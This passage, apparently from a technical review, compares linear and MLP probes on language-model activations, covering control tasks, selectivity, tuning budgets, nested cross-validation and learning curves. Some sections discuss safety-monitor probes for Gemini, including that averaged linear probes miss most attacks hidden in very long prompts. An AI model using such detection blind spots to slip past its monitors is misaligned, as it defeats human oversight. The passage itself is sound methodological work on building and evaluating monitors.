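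Low selectivity doesn't prove that the MLP got its tagging score by memorizing. Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorize when no other strategy would help, but with real labels the probe may find an easier rule to learn. Memorized tags also work on new sentences, so they count toward the probe's population score and aren't estimation error in the sense used earlier. Selectivity can therefore help us interpret an observed gap, but we can't use it to correct the gap.

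Probes with nearly equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear and ten MLP probes and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns inside phrases, but they often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combines them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

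They also probed a recurrent network that takes ELMo's word embeddings as input but was never trained to use context. The linear probe scored 96.3 on this network and the MLP 97.1, a gap of +0.8, compared with +0.1 on ELMo's first layer. MLP probes alone would have shown almost no difference between the trained and untrained networks (97.3 and 97.1).

### What each restraint did

Hewitt and Liang varied five settings, looking for values that raised selectivity without much loss of accuracy.

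Reducing the **hidden size** worked well. For tagging, they cut the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 45, 10, 4 and 2. With 10 units, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. They conclude that commonly used MLP probes, which have hundreds of units or more, are overparameterized.

**Fewer training examples** also raised selectivity on tagging. The probes were trained on all 39,832 sentences, then on 4,000 (roughly 10%) and 400 (roughly 1%). The paper's explanation is that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize each word. But part of the rise is automatic, because with 400 sentences many more of the test words are new, and no probe can have learned the random tag of a word that wasn't in its training data.

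**L2 regularization**, which they applied as weight decay with constants of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, worked at some values and not others, and nothing indicated beforehand which would work. It helped most on the dependency task described below. They did not normalize the constant by batch size, so 0.1 in another paper may correspond to a different strength.

**Dropout** sets a random subset of values to zero at each training step, here between 20% and 80% of them. It was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective. At 40% dropout, the tagging MLP's selectivity fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1, and the selectivity of an MLP with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

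Hewitt and Liang don't test why dropout failed. A likely reason is that the control task also requires generalization, since the probe has to recognize a familiar word in an unfamiliar sentence. Dropout makes a probe rely less on any single coordinate, which can help it recognize words as well as tag them. Consistent with this, the MLP's control accuracy rose along with its tagging accuracy. The linear probe's control accuracy fell by four points, perhaps because it has too little capacity to memorize the vocabulary under the added noise.

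**Early stopping**, here a fixed limit on gradient steps, had little effect on tagging selectivity, even as the limit was lowered in stages from 100,000 steps (about 40 passes through the data) to 1,500 (about 0.6 of a pass). Common words make up most of any text and recur many times even in part of one pass, so the probe may learn their random tags almost as soon as their real ones. Early stopping did make the MLPs more selective on the dependency task.

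These results rank regularizers by selectivity, on a training set with several hundred thousand labelled words. Estimation error is small at that size, and tagging accuracy stayed between 97.0 and 97.5 for every probe in the table. The conclusion that a linear probe can read almost all of ELMo's part-of-speech information therefore holds under all of these settings. We can't infer from this ranking which regularizer would best help an MLP trained on 500 labels, where overfitting directly lowers accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also picked their recommended settings by hand and report scores on the development set, so the reported selectivity of those settings is probably a little too high.

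### A task on which MLPs stayed ahead

Their other task is dependency edge prediction. For each word in a sentence, the probe predicts which word it grammatically depends on, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

The simple probe here is bilinear and scores a candidate j for word i as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a matrix of weights. The MLP takes the two activations concatenated as its input. A small MLP can copy any linear probe but generally not a bilinear one, because it has to approximate the products between the two activations. The representational gap on this task could therefore be negative, and an MLP lead is harder to dismiss as a result of the MLP's greater flexibility.

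| Probe | Dependency accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, 0.4 dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear, weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, 0.4 dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
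| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

With default settings, the one-layer MLP leads the bilinear probe by 3.3 points. With the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose for each probe, the MLP trails by 0.5 points, because regularization raised the bilinear probe's score by 2.0 points and lowered the MLP's by 1.8. The 0.5-point difference is best read as a tie, since another table in the paper lists 89.7 for what appears to be the same default bilinear probe that scores 89.0 in this comparison.

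This doesn't show that the MLP's advantage was spurious. Hewitt and Liang chose these settings partly for selectivity, and a weight decay of 0.1 evidently restrains the MLP enough to reduce its accuracy. If we take the most accurate version of each probe in their table, the one-layer MLP leads by 2.8 points, and a two-layer MLP with dropout leads by 3.7, at 94.7. Their conclusion that a bilinear probe misses some of ELMo's information about syntax is reasonable.

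One comparison in their text, however, uses different settings for the two probes. The text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe with no regularization, against −0.7 for the MLP. In the table, 16.7 is the selectivity of the bilinear probe with dropout, and the default bilinear probe has 6.6. The two default probes therefore differ in selectivity by 7.3 points, not 17.4.

### Stopping time and size on a later model

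Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, repeated much of this search on multilingual BERT with English, French and Spanish tagging data. They tried over 10,000 combinations of settings and averaged the results of each over four seeds. Stopping before 24,000 gradient steps could make probes worse, and training much longer helped little. A weight decay of 0.01 worked better than larger values.

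By contrast, a limit of 1,500 steps hardly affected Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes, but each of their steps covered more text than one of Zhu and Rudzicz's. Hewitt and Liang make one pass through the training data in about 2,500 steps, or some 16 sentences per step. Zhu and Rudzicz need about 6,000 steps, which on their English data is only about 30 words per step. They also use small learning rates, of at most 0.0001. Under Adam, the optimizer in Hewitt and Liang's setup, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 1,500 steps can shift it by only about 0.15. Probes stopped that early may have been undertrained. A step limit that is harmless in one study can therefore be far too low in another.

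The studies also disagree about size. Hewitt and Liang found linear and bilinear probes the most selective. Zhu and Rudzicz agree that smaller probes are generally better, but without weight decay their best had one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units and beat probes with no hidden layer at all. So the rule that linear probes are the most selective does not hold for every language model and control task. (Zhu and Rudzicz draw their random labels uniformly, while Hewitt and Liang match the frequencies of the real tags.)

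### Should anyone restrain a probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for selective probes altogether. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T. A probe's expected log loss is

loss = H(T | R) + KL

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when R is known, and KL measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative, so every probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, and the probe with the lowest loss comes closest. On this view a researcher should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues add that there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes it.

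Zhu and Rudzicz reply that the difference is real. Since H(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R), where I is the mutual information, a low loss can come from an informative activation or from a probe that fits well. That matters when comparing two layers or two models. When a linear and an MLP probe read the same activations, however, H(T | R) is the same for both and cancels:

loss of linear − loss of MLP = KL of linear − KL of MLP.

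The gap then measures only how closely each probe approximates the true probabilities, not how much information the activations contain. The quality of the approximation depends on the probe's form, its sample and its training. Following the advice to "use the best probe" also requires tuning, because an overfitted MLP gives a worse estimate than a well-regularized linear probe.

Pimentel and colleagues point out that, on their information-theoretic view, if every word in every sentence gets a unique activation, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the original text. We would therefore learn about the text from an ideal probe, but nothing about the language model. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

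Later that year, in *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to include ease of extraction. They plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes how much accuracy a representation offers across levels of complexity. They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense as the only goal, because accuracy alone leads back to the problem above, and simplicity alone would make the best representation a list that gives each word its own coordinate.

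To compare linear and MLP probes on one scale, they measured a probe's complexity by how well it could memorize shuffled labels. They shuffled the labels of individual examples, retrained the probe and recorded its accuracy on the shuffled training set. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 probes with zero (a linear probe) to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units and dropout of up to 0.5. On tagging, probes that could memorize little were as accurate as those that could memorize much. They attribute this to tagging being easy, since looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data is 86% accurate in English. On the harder task of full dependency parsing, accuracy did rise with complexity.

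A frontier is more informative than a single accuracy gap because it shows how much extra capacity the extra accuracy requires. It still depends on the tuning budget. If the 50 random draws miss a good MLP, the frontier understates the accuracy possible at that capacity, and readers can't distinguish this from a limit of the representation.

### The selectivity gap in newer models

In 2025, *Model Internal Sleuthing* applied control tasks to 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. Its probes identify a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. The paper defines the linear separability gap as the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's. This gap is mostly negative, which the paper takes as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations.

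Halfway through Qwen2.5-7B, on English lexemes, the MLP's accuracy is 0.831 and the linear probe's is 0.769, a lead of 0.062. On random labels the MLP leads by about 0.11, so its selectivity is 0.051 lower than the linear probe's. Reporting only accuracy or only selectivity will therefore mislead readers who expect the other.

The two probes are also trained differently. The linear probe is a least-squares fit with a fixed L2 penalty of 0.01, which is probably negligible in most directions because the fit sums over tens of thousands of words. The MLP has 64 hidden units, weight decay and early stopping. This difference can matter a lot, as it does on Turkish lexemes, where the MLP's accuracy is 0.639 and the linear probe's is 0.878 at the same depth in the same model. The MLP still comes out as more selective, by 0.125, because it trails the linear probe by even more on the control task (0.511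 against 0.875). The paper interprets positive selectivity gaps of this kind as extra signal that only the MLP extracts. A likely cause of the MLP's low accuracy is that 64 units are too few to separate thousands of lexemes, since the Turkish data contain 3,776 lexemes in only 20,881 words.

Selectivity can also be close to zero because of the task itself. The Chinese data have 11,184 dictionary forms and 11,237 written forms, so almost every word is its own lexeme. The real task, like the control task, is then to recognize each word and recall its label. Both probes have a selectivity within 0.01 of zero halfway through Qwen2.5-7B, which is not evidence for or against the model storing lexemes linearly.

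### Applying selectivity to a truth label

The control task relies on words that recur, so that a probe can learn the random tag of "dog" in one sentence and use it in another. A truth probe, however, usually classifies whole statements, most of which occur only once. If each statement gets a random label, nothing in the training set predicts the labels in the test set, and every probe scores about 50% on the control task. A linear probe with 90% accuracy and an MLP with 93% then have selectivities of 40 and 43 points, which differ by the same 3 points as their accuracies, so the control adds no information to the comparison.

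We could instead randomize something that does recur, such as the city in "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru". Every statement about Lyon would get the same random label, and the test set would contain new statements about the same cities. This would measure how easily each probe recognizes cities, but it breaks the rule that related examples should stay on one side of the split. If all statements about Lyon are in the training set, accuracy on the control task returns to 50%.

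Having only two labels can also let both probes memorize the control task. If the dataset has 1,000 cities and activations with d = 4,096 identify them clearly, Cover's theorem implies that the linear probe can memorize all their labels, and so can the MLP. Both control accuracies would be near 100%, and the control would again fail to separate the probes. Hewitt and Liang avoided this because their vocabulary was too large for the linear probe to memorize completely.

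The shuffled-label measure from *Pareto Probing* suits truth labels better because it does not require recurring units. On a small dataset, a weakly regularized linear or MLP probe will fit the shuffled labels perfectly, but stronger regularization lowers the share it fits. A researcher could adjust each probe's penalty until both fit the same share of shuffled labels, then compare their accuracy on real labels. This would equalize memorization, which no shared value of λ can do. However, it would not give either probe its best settings, as the MLP's loss of 1.8 points on the dependency task illustrates, so it cannot replace tuning each probe separately on validation data.

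## 113 datasets with ten settings per probe: what equal tuning means

Researchers who tune each probe separately must still decide how much tuning each one should get. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried ten settings for each of five kinds of probe on 113 datasets. They mainly wanted to know whether probes work better on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation as a small number of active features. For comparison, they needed strong ordinary probes, including a linear probe and an MLP trained on the same activations.

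### The baseline probes

Each dataset contains texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main results come from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model whose activations have 3,584 coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues take the last token's activation at layer 20 and train probes on up to 1,024 examples. Their test sets have at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average.

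The five kinds of probe are:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression without a penalty on the leading principal components
- k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an activation by the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- an MLP with one to three hidden layers

For each kind they try ten settings and keep the one with the highest validation AUROC.

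With balanced classes and the full training set, logistic regression has the highest test AUROC on more datasets than any other kind of probe. But with five kinds of probe, one can have the most wins with as few as 24 of the 113 datasets, and a count of wins leaves out the margins. Some margins must be tiny. For example, a single autoencoder feature detects the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.999, so any competent probe will score close to 1 and the winner will lead only in the third decimal place.

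Kantamneni and colleagues also trained their probes at 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples, but their February 2025 preprint doesn't show how the gap between logistic regression and the MLP changes with size. It pools the baselines at each size and reports only how much the autoencoder probes add to the pool. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a Python package based on the paper's code, can run the baselines with scarce data and saves a separate result for every dataset and method, so anyone who runs it could work out the missing comparison.

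### Equal trials, unequal coverage

For logistic regression, the ten settings differ only in the strength of the penalty. The strengths run from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in equal ratios, so each is about 13 times the one before. If the best strength lies in this range, one of the ten is within a factor of 3.6 of it.

The MLP has four numbers to set. There are three depths, three widths (16, 32 or 64 units), five learning rates and five penalties, which makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 combinations. Ten random draws cover about 4% of them. The chance that at least one draw lands in the best 5% of combinations is

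1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 draws.

How much this hurts the MLP depends on how many combinations are nearly as good as the best. If half of them are, a search of ten draws will miss them all about one time in a thousand. If only the learning rate matters, ten draws have an 89% chance of including the best of its five values. If the penalty matters too, the chance of drawing the best pair is 34%. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, but the number of good combinations can be small. Hollinsworth and colleagues' MLP gained 0.028 in AUROC when they retuned it for a new language model.

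The two probes' penalty ranges also differ, which more draws wouldn't fix. The MLP's penalties run from 10⁻⁵ to only 10⁻². The names of its settings match those in scikit-learn, a Python library that puts the two probes' penalties on roughly the same scale. If the study used that library, seven of the ten penalties for logistic regression are stronger than any the MLP could draw, and the strongest is ten million times the MLP's maximum. As we saw earlier, the same value is not equally strict for both probes, but that can hardly make up for such a large difference. In the constructed case with two round clouds, the best linear probe needed a very heavy penalty. On a dataset like that, only the linear probe's search includes a heavy enough penalty, so the MLP has to rely on a small width or a low learning rate to avoid overfitting.

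### Three ways to match effort

Giving each probe the same number of tuning trials, as Kantamneni and colleagues do, is easy to carry out and report, but it favors the probe with fewer hyperparameters.

Matching by compute favors the linear probe even more. One pass through the data takes about 64 times as many multiplications for an MLP with 64 hidden units as for a linear probe, so equal compute would allow dozens of linear probe settings for each MLP setting, which is more than the linear probe can benefit from. Compute for training probes also rarely limits a probing study. Running the language model over the prompts usually takes far more compute than training small probes, and both probes can reuse the saved activations.

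The third option is to compare the **expected best validation score** at each budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed this in *Show Your Work* (2019). Suppose a researcher has tried N random settings and sorted their validation scores from v₁ (lowest) to v_N (highest). If we draw k of these scores at random, with repeats allowed, the best of them is no higher than vᵢ with probability (i/N)^k. The expected best score is therefore

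Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)^k − ((i−1)/N)^k]

and plotting it against k shows how quickly each probe benefits from tuning. In Dodge and colleagues' own example, which classifies the sentiment of movie reviews, logistic regression has the higher expected score up to about ten settings, and a convolutional neural network has the higher one after that.

An invented example shows how this could affect a count of wins. Suppose that on every dataset the best 5% of MLP settings reach an AUROC of 0.93 and the rest reach 0.88, while the linear probe reaches 0.90 with almost any penalty. After ten draws, the MLP's expected best is 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.90, so the two probes tie on average. But ten draws miss the good MLP settings on 60% of the datasets, and the linear probe wins on those. After 59 draws, the MLP's expected best is 0.928 and it wins on 95% of the datasets. Logistic regression could therefore be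 "most often the best" at ten settings even if a well-tuned MLP beat it on every dataset.

The right tuning budget depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone building a probe who will try only ten settings should compare the probes at ten. Someone who wants to know how the language model stores a concept should compare them after tuning both until their curves flatten. Even then, the curves are flat only within the ranges searched, and the MLP may need a stronger penalty than any on the list.

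### How much selection flatters the winner

A curve of best validation scores also rises for a less useful reason, which is that more trials mean more chances to be lucky. We can calculate this selection optimism for a simple case. Suppose m settings all have the same true AUROC, A, and each validation score is A plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The best score is below A + σx only if all m scores are, which happens with probability Φ(x)^m. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and the average best score is

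A + σe_m, where e_m = ∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

and φ is the standard normal density. Numerical integration gives e_m = 0.56 for two settings, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of ten equally good settings therefore looks 1.54 standard errors better than it is.

With 1,024 labels, Kantamneni and colleagues have about 205 validation examples. An AUROC near 0.9 measured on that many examples has a standard error of roughly 0.02. If all settings were equally good, the highest validation AUROC among ten would therefore be 0.03 too high, and the highest among a hundred would be 0.05 too high.

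In practice the settings share one validation set, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the optimism shrinks to σe_m√(1−ρ). Ten logistic regressions that differ only in their penalty will tend to make similar mistakes, whereas the mistakes of ten MLPs with different depths, learning rates and initial weights will probably be less similar. If the correlations were 0.95 and 0.80, the optimism would be 0.34σ for the linear probe and 0.69σ for the MLP. So the MLP's validation score can be more inflated even when both probes get the same number of trials.

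The test scores that Kantamneni and colleagues report are free of this inflation, but a noisy validation set can still lead them to choose a mediocre setting. If the true scores of the settings vary with standard deviation τ, the setting with the best validation score beats the average setting by e_m√(τ² + σ²) on the validation data, and only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With ten settings and τ = σ = 0.02, the lead is 0.044, of which half is a real gain from tuning and half will disappear on new data.

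In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describe being misled by this kind of luck. At first they took the highest test score among the methods, and autoencoder probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose the method by validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

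Kantamneni and colleagues found a different problem when they let autoencoder probes use every token in the prompt. These probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% for autoencoder probes that used only the last token. When the baselines could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. Better tuning would not have made the first comparison fair, because the baselines used only the last token.

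### Choosing settings with few labels

In the experiments with scarce data, Kantamneni and colleagues count validation examples as part of the label budget, so they have to choose settings differently depending on the number of labels, n.

| Labels (n) | How they choose a setting | Labels used to train | Labels used to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Training score | n | the same n |
| 4–12 | Leave-two-out cross-validation | n − 2 | 2 at a time |
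| 13–128 | Six-fold cross-validation | about 5n/6 | about n/6 at a time |
| above 128 | One 80/20 split | 0.8n | 0.2n |

With two or three labels, almost any probe separates the training examples perfectly, so the training score doesn't help choose between settings. Leave-two-out cross-validation trains on all but two examples, tests on those two, and repeats this for every pair. With 12 balanced labels there are 66 pairs. AUROC is defined only for the 36 pairs that contain one example of each class, and for each of those it is either 0 or 1 unless the probe gives both examples the same score. Six-fold cross-validation divides the labeled examples into six parts and holds out each part once.

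The switch from cross-validation to a single split makes the validation score nearly twice as noisy, even though the training set is larger. With about 103 labels, cross-validation uses every label once for validation. With about 143, the next size tested, the single split leaves only 29 for validation. A drop in test performance between these two sizes could therefore come from worse choices of settings. The drop would probably be larger for an MLP, because its performance varies more with the settings.

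Small validation sets also produce ties. If a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class and its true AUROC is 0.90, it will rank both positives above both negatives in a validation set of four about 72% of the time. Several of the ten settings, and several kinds of probe, will then often have a perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues report that most methods had perfect validation AUROC at small sizes. They broke these ties in favor of autoencoder probes, so their procedure mostly chose autoencoder probes at those sizes. Someone who saw only how often each method was chosen could easily mistake the effect of this rule for an advantage with scarce data.

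When several probe settings tie for best, the software may choose one without the researcher noticing, for instance by keeping the first in the list. If the list starts with the weakest penalty, every tie goes to the weakest penalty. Breaking ties by log loss is also biased, although it seems more principled. Under a very strong penalty, the log loss stays close to 0.69, the value for guessing, even if the ranking is perfect. A researcher using this rule would therefore reject the difference-of-means probe that was optimal in the constructed case. It is safer to report the average test score of all the tied settings, which equals the expected score from picking one at random.

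### Nested cross-validation

Kantamneni and colleagues can afford large test sets because they only pretend to have few labels. A researcher with 100 labels in total has to tune and test on the same 100. Ordinary cross-validation would give an inflated score if the researcher used it to pick the best setting and then reported that setting's score. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search inside each training set. With five folds at both levels, it works as follows:

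1. Divide the 100 labels into five outer folds of 20 and set one aside.
2. Divide the other 80 into five inner folds of 16. Try all ten settings, each time training on 64 labels and checking on 16.
3. Retrain the best setting on all 80 labels and score it once on the 20 set aside.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

No label is used both to choose a probe and to test it, but only if the inner search includes every choice, such as the layer and the kind of preprocessing, and related prompts stay in the same fold at both levels. The five rounds may select five different settings, so the result describes the tuning procedure rather than one particular probe. That suits a comparison of linear and MLP probes, since the question is how well each kind performs when properly tuned.

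Nested cross-validation takes 255 training runs for each kind of probe, compared with 51 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation followed by a final fit. The extra runs take little compute for small probes, but having fewer training labels matters more. The search picks the settings that work best with 64 labels, and the tested probes train on 80, while the final probe could train on all 100. Having fewer labels usually hurts an MLP more than a linear probe, so the procedure will tend to understate how well the MLP would do with all 100. A fixed split into 60 training, 20 validation and 20 test labels would be worse, since it trains on fewer labels and tests on only 20 instead of all 100.

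The five scores aren't independent, because any two of the outer training sets share 60 of their 80 labels. The spread between the scores therefore tends to understate the uncertainty of their average.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues matched effort across their Gemini probes by training every kind with 100 random seeds, and they used the same fixed settings for all of them. Their training set has 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They trained for 1,000 steps on the full training set using AdamW, an adaptive optimizer with weight decay. The learning rate was 0.0001 and the weight decay was 0.003.

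The linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens in the prompt. Most of the other probes first pass each token's activation through an MLP with two layers of width 100. An attention probe then learns how much weight to give each token, while related designs take the highest score in the prompt or the highest average over a short window.

The linear probe thus had as many trials as the others, but a new seed barely changes its results. Its weighted test error was 0.064 with the median seed and 0.062 with the best of 100 seeds, chosen on validation data. The same selection lowered the error of one nonlinear probe from 0.076 to 0.045. A linear probe benefits much more from a better learning rate, penalty or number of steps, but these stayed fixed at values that Kramár and colleagues had tuned for attention probes.

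Kramár and colleagues tried their methods on 12 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, again with Gemma-2-9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the logistic regression from the earlier study had 0.944. (A table in the Gemini paper gives 0.951 for the latter.) They attribute this gap to their training setup, which they had optimized for probes with at least 10 or 100 times more parameters, and they sensibly use the earlier logistic regression as the linear baseline. The best nonlinear probes scored 0.975, which is 0.03 above that baseline. The lead would have appeared to be 0.16 if they had used their own linear probe instead.

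The problem was probably that the linear probes stopped training well short of the optimum. At this learning rate, 1,000 steps of an Adam-type optimizer can move a weight by only about 0.1. In the usual form of AdamW, weight decay shrinks a weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay constant. This adds up to 0.03% over the whole run, which is far too little to regularize anything, so the step limit was effectively the only restraint on the weights. The choice of seed should also make no difference to a fully trained linear probe with an L2 penalty, but here the best seed on the test data beat the median seed by 0.014, the largest difference for any kind of probe.

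The training setup may not explain the whole difference between 0.814 and 0.944, because the earlier logistic regression reads only the last token, while the averaged linear probe uses all of them. On three datasets about news topics, the averaged probe did about as well as logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.97 on each. On a virtue-ethics dataset, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.99 for logistic regression. Each prompt in that dataset describes a scene and ends with a character trait, and the label is whether the trait fits. The activations before the trait can't contain the answer, so averaging over all the tokens probably dilutes the answer.

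Kramár and colleagues had no separately tuned logistic regression for the cyber-attack task itself. The weighted test error is 6.2% for the linear probe, 3.5% for a basic attention probe and 2.5% for the best probes trained on short prompts. When they resampled their seeds, the best probes beat the linear probe every time. This rules out a lucky seed as the explanation, but every linear seed had the same settings, so we can't tell from resampling whether better settings would have narrowed the gap.

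We also can't tell how much of the gap is due to nonlinearity, because the main results include no plain MLP probe that averages over tokens as the linear probe does. Even among linear probes, the method of combining tokens greatly affects the results. The averaged linear probe misses 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A linear probe that uses the highest value of a running average misses under 2%, but it raises false alarms on 14% of harmless long prompts.

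The nonlinear probes also benefited from a design search, and the linear probe had no comparable one. Kramár and colleagues started from an attention probe and used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well, to generate and evaluate about 2,500 probe designs. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their errors independent, the one with the best score would appear about 3.5 standard errors better than it was. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in the search came from lucky seeds. The final designs also improved less on test data than the search had suggested. To reduce the noise, they scored each design on several seeds.

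Results on one dataset suggest that nonlinearity may bring a real benefit. On a test of commonsense morality, logistic regression on the last token has an AUROC of 0.83. Kantamneni and colleagues raised this to 0.86 with an attention probe that has no MLP layer, and Kramár and colleagues reached 0.94 with attention probes that include one. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP layer may explain the improvement, but their probes also have ten sets of attention weights instead of one and were trained differently. Removing only the MLP layer and retuning the rest of the probe would show how much of the 0.08 difference comes from nonlinearity.

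## Monitoring probes: learning curves from ten examples upward

Tuning both probes well makes a comparison fair at one training-set size, but the result may reverse at another. This problem often affects builders of safety monitors, who may have only tens or hundreds of labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 trace learning curves for such probes, plotting test score against the number of training examples. None includes an MLP, but they show how many labels a linear probe needs on real activations and how easily a researcher can use hundreds more labels than the curve shows.

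### Four measures from one curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's loss on new data against n, the number of labelled examples it was trained on. They call this the loss-data curve. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task costs 1 bit per label. Let L(n) be the average loss over many random training sets of size n. The curve then yields four measures:

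- The loss at n is the height of the curve at one size. Most papers report this slice, usually as accuracy or AUROC.
- The online code length is L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n), the area under the curve up to n.
- The ε sample complexity is the smallest n at which L(n) is no greater than a chosen target ε.
- The surplus description length is the area between the curve and the target, Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), with i running over all sizes.

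Whitney and colleagues keep the probe fixed and compare representations, but the same measures can compare two probes on the same activations. If both probes are trained perfectly, the difference between their learning curves approaches the representational gap as the training-set size n grows, with the gap measured in loss instead of AUROC.

The online code length comes from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels one by one. Before each label, both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next one. The total cost is

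code length = −Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the labels before number i. A probe that learns quickly soon makes the remaining labels cheap to send, so the code length reflects, as Voita (2020) puts it in a summary of the work, both the probe's quality and the effort needed to reach it. In practice researchers retrain the probe at perhaps 10 or 20 sizes and use each version for the next block of labels.

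Voita and Titov measured code lengths on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task. On ELMo's lowest layer, an MLP probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so the random tags looked easier. But the code lengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The probe eventually learned the random tags, but it needed many more examples.

Rankings can reverse in real data as the training set grows. Whitney and colleagues found that ELMo's lowest layer had the shortest code of three layers with 461 labelled words and the longest with 474,838. They also compared three representations of handwritten digits, one of which summarized each image in eight numbers. That representation had the lowest loss with 60 images (0.70, against 0.88 and 1.54) and the highest with 31,936 (0.13, against 0.05 and 0.10). Presumably a probe can learn to use eight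 numbers from few examples, but they leave out details that a probe could use with more data. Similarly, a linear probe may do better than an MLP with few examples and worse with many.

### Two crossing curves

Suppose that with n training examples, the linear probe's loss is 0.40 + 6/n bits and the MLP's is 0.30 + 30/n bits, both capped at 1 bit. The MLP's loss approaches a lower limit as n grows, but its 1/n term is five times as large.

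| Labels (n) | Linear, loss | MLP, loss | Linear, code length | MLP, code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.460 | 0.600 | 60 | 85 |
| 240 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 121 | 153 |
| 1,000 | 0.406 | 0.330 | 433 | 424 |
| 10,000 | 0.401 | 0.303 | 4,047 | 3,193 |

The linear probe beats the MLP by 0.14 bits at 100 labels but loses by 0.08 bits at 1,000. The learning curves cross at 240 labels, but the code lengths don't cross until about 880 because they include the MLP's higher losses on the early labels. Code length is therefore a poor guide to which probe is better at the current training-set size.

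Whitney and colleagues prefer sample complexity because it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but its ranking of the probes depends on the target loss. The linear probe needs 60 labels to reach a loss of 0.5, and the MLP needs 150. For a loss of 0.35, the MLP needs 600 labels and the linear probe never reaches that loss. The ranking by surplus description length also changes with the target. At 0.5 it is 10.5 bits for the linear probe and 37 for the MLP, but at 0.35 it is infinite for the linear probe. If the question is how the language model stores a concept, the target should be close to the best loss that either probe can reach. Someone building a monitor can set the target to whatever performance the monitor needs.

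These measures have two weaknesses for comparing probes. The usual ways of estimating sample complexity assume that more data never makes a probe worse, but the unpenalized linear probe in the constructed case got much worse between 1,000 and 4,000 labels. The measures also use log loss by default, so they are biased against heavily penalized probes, just as breaking ties by log loss was. Whitney and colleagues allow other scores for sample complexity, but calculating code length requires probabilities.

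### Three concepts, 10 to 590 examples

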